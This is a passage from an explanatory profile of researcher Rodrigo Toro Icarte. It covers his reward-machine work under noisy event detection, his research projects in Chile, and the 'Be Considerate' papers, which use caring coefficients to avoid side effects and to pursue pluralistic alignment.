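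|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders about outside | Does the chores |
| Colour matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

In all four environments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as one with perfect event detection, and ended up performing about as well. PPO with a recurrent network and no access to the machine's structure failed in the three environments where the team tested it. Li and colleagues proved that temporal dependency modelling can in principle give the correct probabilities in any partially observable environment, while the other two methods sometimes can't, however good their detectors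 are.

This answers the objection about noise only in part. In each of the three larger environments, the team trained the predictor on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true events and machine states. The method therefore needs access to those labels during training, and each new reward machine needs a new predictor. The predictor may also be inaccurate if some events are rare in the training data. The other two methods can use a general-purpose detector. In the traffic light environment, GPT-4o with no special training detected events nearly as well as a purpose-built network, although the team tested it only on recorded episodes and did not train an agent with it.

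### Learning from noisy events, or from none

By 2026, other groups were working on learning reward machines without reliable event detectors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presented Prob-IRM, which learns a machine from noisy events. Its logic-based learning program weighs a machine's simplicity against penalties for the traces it fails to explain. The program can leave some traces unexplained, so a few false readings need not make the machine more complicated. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than PPO with a recurrent network, across a range of noise levels. Unlike in the cookie task, the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, and only the event readings are unreliable.

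Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, used no event detectors. Their program infers both the machine's transitions and the labelling function from the actions of an agent that already performs the task well, without access to rewards, events or machine states. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The program collects such pairs and gives them to a solver, which searches for a machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states.

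They proved that it is enough to consider histories of up to |S| × u² steps, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the largest number of states the machine might have. Longer histories can't rule out any machine that fits all the shorter ones. For a grid of 16 squares and a machine with at most four states, the limit is 256 steps. There are enormously many possible histories of that length, so the method also includes a way to request only the most useful extensions. The demonstrations were all in small grid worlds. The method also needs an expert to observe, whereas the agent in the cookie task learned its machine from its own trial and error.

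## What has he worked on since returning to Chile, and what has he written about safety?

Toro Icarte seems to have started work at PUC shortly before he formally completed his doctorate in 2022. ANID lists him as a full-time assistant professor of engineering there from 2021 to the present.

He also belongs to CENIA, Chile's national centre for AI research. PUC and three other Chilean universities sponsor the centre, and Soto, one of his master's supervisors, directs it. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023) and *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) both list him as an associate researcher in its line on deep learning for vision and language. ANID's *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA* (2024) instead lists him among the centre's young researchers (*investigadores jóvenes*).

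Toro Icarte's research line at CENIA, on vision and language, also covers reinforcement learning and heuristic search, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024). Reward machines would also fit fairly well in CENIA's neuro-symbolic AI line, which tries to build knowledge and reasoning into learning systems. Baier belongs to that line.

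### Research with colleagues in Chile

The project closest to his thesis was *Real-Time Heuristic Search with LTLf Goals* (2022), which Toro Icarte wrote with Jaime Middleton and Baier. In heuristic search, a program looks for a path through a graph using a heuristic, an estimate of how far each point is from the goal. In the real-time version, the program can't plan the whole path in advance, so it looks a short way ahead, moves, and corrects its estimates as it goes.

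Real-time search methods normally aim only to reach a goal. Middleton, Toro Icarte and Baier also put conditions on the path, such as fetching a key first or staying out of a certain room. They wrote these conditions in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for sequences that end. Their method turns the formula into an automaton and searches over pairs of a position and an automaton state. An agent with a reward machine learns over the same kind of pair, but this program already has a map and doesn't need to discover rewards by trial and error.

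They adapted an existing search algorithm to these pairs and built heuristics for temporal goals from existing heuristics for ordinary goals. They also tried a greedy version of the algorithm that concentrates on making progress through the automaton. On standard benchmarks, the greedy version could do much better than the plain one for a variety of goals.

A second project applied RL to "dew computing", in which phones and other small devices share computing work over a local network. Toro Icarte, Sanabria, Tapia and Neyem used PPO to train an agent to assign jobs to devices in a simulated network. In *Solving Task Scheduling Problems in Dew Computing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they reported that it distributed jobs better than existing methods, even over sequences five times longer than those in training, with gains of up to 77 percent over rules designed by people. A simulation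 can't establish how well the method would work on real devices.

He wrote *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* with Álvaro Labarca and Denis Parra, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. A sequential recommender suggests the next item, such as a film or a product, based on the user's previous choices. According to CENIA, reinforcement learning was surprisingly effective compared with traditional methods. This is unexpected because reinforcement learning is designed to maximise long-term reward, whereas recommenders are often tested on whether they predict the very next choice.

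In a 2025 paper, which dblp lists as *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Toro Icarte, Felipe del Río, Soto and others looked for an inductive bias in the make-up of the training data. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one way of generalising to another, and researchers often build it into the design of the model. Systematic generalisation means coping with new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen blue spheres and red cubes should also recognise a blue cube.

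Toro Icarte has also kept working with McIlraith's group in Toronto, on topics including noisy event detectors. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), he, Andrew Li, Pashootan Vaezipoor and McIlraith designed robotics tasks with many possible solutions, where finding the best one requires looking thousands of steps ahead. They made sure that an agent could solve the tasks without special exploration methods, but found that standard RL methods still often neglected long-term effects because they discount later rewards. General-purpose hierarchical methods also struggled unless they could use extra knowledge about the task.

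### Safety in the thesis

Toro Icarte ended his thesis by discussing how reward machines might help with three other long-standing problems in RL: making an agent's behaviour interpretable, guaranteeing that an optimal policy is safe, and building agents that understand instructions. In the abstract, he describes these as possible uses of reward machines, not as results.

He had already worked on instruction following in *LTL2Action* (2021), with Vaezipoor, Li and McIlraith. They trained an agent to follow instructions written in LTL, using a method that exploits how LTL builds long formulas from short ones. The agent could carry out instructions it had never seen in training, in grid-like and continuous environments.

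On interpretability, he had co-written *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (2021) with Maayan Shvo, Li and McIlraith. Their program learns finite state machines that classify a sequence of observations as early as possible, which could be useful for monitoring patients or detecting intruders. Toro Icarte and his co-authors reported accuracy comparable to an LSTM's, and a person can inspect and change the machines. Interpreting an agent is harder because, although a reward machine makes the task readable, the policy the agent learns is often a neural network.

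A guarantee that the optimal policy is safe also depends on what the programmer put into the reward machine. In the coffee task, the optimal policy avoids the decorations if the agent's moves never fail and a clear route exists. But if a cat is asleep on the shortest route and the machine has no event for cats, the optimal policy runs over the cat.

### Adding other people's future to the reward

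*Be Considerate* addressed this problem of incomplete objectives. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari is the first author and Toro Icarte the third, between Klassen and McIlraith. All four gave Toronto affiliations when they released the preprint in June 2021, and the paper appeared at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2022.

Other researchers had already tried to stop agents from causing side effects, for instance by rewarding an agent for preserving its own ability to complete future tasks. Alamdari and colleagues objected that this considers only what the agent can do. An agent that takes the only key to a workshop can still get in, so a measure of its own options might not register any harm. They also noted that an effect can be good for one person and bad for another.

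Their agent instead receives a bonus or penalty for the state in which it leaves the world. In the basic setting, it acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, and then others act. Its new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the agent's original reward and γ is the discount factor. Each V is a value function, which gives the total future reward someone can expect if the agent leaves the world in state s′. The right value functions are unknown to the agent, so it weights each one by its probability P(V) and adds them up. Different value functions can stand for different people, or for different guesses about what one person wants.

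Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The agent optimizes only for its own reward if α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, and ignores that reward if α₁ is 0.

Under this formula, the agent may do better by never finishing, because if the others' expected return is negative, it takes the penalty only when it reaches a terminal state. The paper proves that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and it is always possible to finish. Under those conditions, stalling forever would give the agent an infinitely negative return.

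### The agent that returns the key

The main experiments used a Minecraft-style grid in which two agents each have to make a box. An agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, and there is only one key. Agents lose 1 point for each step.

In the first version, the second agent arrives after the first has left. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't make its box. With α₂ just above 0, the first agent returns the key before leaving. With higher values, it also carries extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, losing 12 points by doing so, and leaves the key near the door the second agent will enter by.

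The two agents' combined reward was highest at an intermediate level of caring (α₂). Above that level, the first agent made large sacrifices to do things that the second could have done with an equal or smaller sacrifice.

In the second version, both agents are in the grid at once. The second follows fixed rules and waits for the key if it isn't there. The first agent now receives a share of the other's expected reward after every step, so it needs information about the other's reward function and not just its value function. The results, with α₁ at 1, were:

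| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so returning it is worthwhile when 90 × α₂ is greater than 1. Letting the second agent go first loses the first agent 8 points and saves the second 8, which is worthwhile only if the first agent cares more about the other than about itself. A tiny amount of caring therefore removed nearly all of the harm, but the example is favourable because the first agent gave up only 1 point to return the key.

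### What counts as considerate?

Adding up expected returns is one way to take others into account. Alamdari and colleagues also tried using the worst case, which is the lowest value that any plausible V gives to the final state. A third option penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gives it no credit for leaving them better off.

They illustrated the difference with a doll that several agents want to play with, one after another. The first agent has to decide where to leave it. With the sum, it puts the doll close to most of the other agents. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. With the third option, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the agents. Even this rule allows harm, since an agent may do damage and then just enough good to make up for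 it.

The agent can also have a separate caring coefficient for each person. In another example, the quickest way to an exit goes through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks on the flowers. A robot that doesn't care about her goes straight through, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks around. With a coefficient of 10, the robot gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer way too. The robot builds the fence because keeping the third agent off the flowers is worth 200 points to it, compared with only 20 at a coefficient of 1.

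### How would the agent know what others value?

The experiments avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is obtaining realistic value functions or probabilities. In the first key experiment, the first agent's reward used the second agent's actual value function, which a household robot doesn't have for the people it lives with. Alamdari and colleagues suggested that an agent might get this information by watching its environment over time, by simulation, or by crowdsourcing, but they did not try to obtain it themselves. If the estimates are wrong, people may believe that a policy protects their wellbeing when it doesn't.

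An earlier method called empathic Q-learning gets around this by having the agent imagine itself in the other's place. But that works only if the two share at least some goals, unlike a robot chef and a person with a nut allergy.

Even perfect knowledge of each person's values would not settle how to compare one person's values with another's. If one person's rewards run into the thousands and another's stay between 0 and 1, the first person's will dominate the sum. The caring coefficients could correct for this, but Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged that the right coefficients may be hard to find.

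The two-stage setting is also limited because people rarely wait for a robot to finish before they act. It is a reasonable approximation for a robot that cleans while the residents are out, but not for one that works among them. Someone could also misuse the method by setting the coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off or treats some people unfairly. As an extra safeguard, Alamdari and colleagues proposed testing finished policies in varied simulations, although they said this would not be foolproof.

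### From side effects to pluralistic alignment

Three years later, the same four researchers applied the idea in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems fit people's diverse values and perspectives. By then Toro Icarte listed PUC and CENIA as his affiliations, and he acknowledged funding from CENIA and a grant from Fondecyt, a Chilean research fund.

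Most of the paper openly restates the earlier work, and it reports no new experiments. It adds a definition of a well-aligned agent. Such an agent should pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the group, and it should try to preserve other people's ability to pursue theirs. It need not conform to their preferences or to social norms. In the paper's example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should clean up after itself, leave some milk for others, and keep allergens out of their food.

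The paper also suggests more ways to combine different people's interests. The 2021 version had considered giving the agent a reward based on whoever is worst off. Alamdari and colleagues added proposals for larger caring coefficients for people or groups with lower expected returns, and for voting to choose one value function for a group.

They also set out in full a variant that the main text of the 2021 preprint had only sketched. It measures what people are still able to do, using options, the skills from hierarchical RL. Each option has an initiation set, the states from which someone can start it. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

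α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · 1(s′ is in I)

where P(I) is the probability that someone will next attempt the option with initiation set I, and the last factor is 1 if they can start it and 0 if they can't.

Suppose the next student is equally likely to want to make pancakes, porridge or pasta, α₁ and γ are 1, and α₂ is 30. If the robot leaves all three possible, it gets a bonus of 30. If it finishes the milk, only pasta remains possible and the bonus falls to 10, so it should finish the milk only if that gains it more than 20 points of its own reward. This version requires less knowledge than the first, because the robot needs to know what people might do but not how much they would enjoy it. But it treats a missed snack and a missed meal alike unless someone adds the values back in, which the paper also allows.

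Alamdari and colleagues said they had not resolved how to define pluralistic alignment for such agents. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the field should work out the social conditions under which aggregating views is legitimate, rather than just add another aggregation rule. The caring coefficients leave that question open. Someone has to decide whose value functions to include and how much each person counts, and the formula works the same way whether or not those decisions are fair.

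### His own view of AI

Toro Icarte is the third of four authors on both papers, so they are evidence of positions he was willing to put his name to, but not necessarily of his personal opinions. He gives a view of his own in a statement on his Toronto page that introduces him as a doctoral student, writing that the ultimate goal of AI is to create agents that "can solve problems in the world as well as humans".

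He thinks most researchers study learning, perception, reasoning or language separately, and that this has led to important advances but also to agents that beat people at a few tasks, such as Go, and are useless at everything else. He wants to combine knowledge, reasoning and learning to build general-purpose agents "with theoretical guarantees and state-of-the-art performance". He does not discuss risks from AI in the statement.
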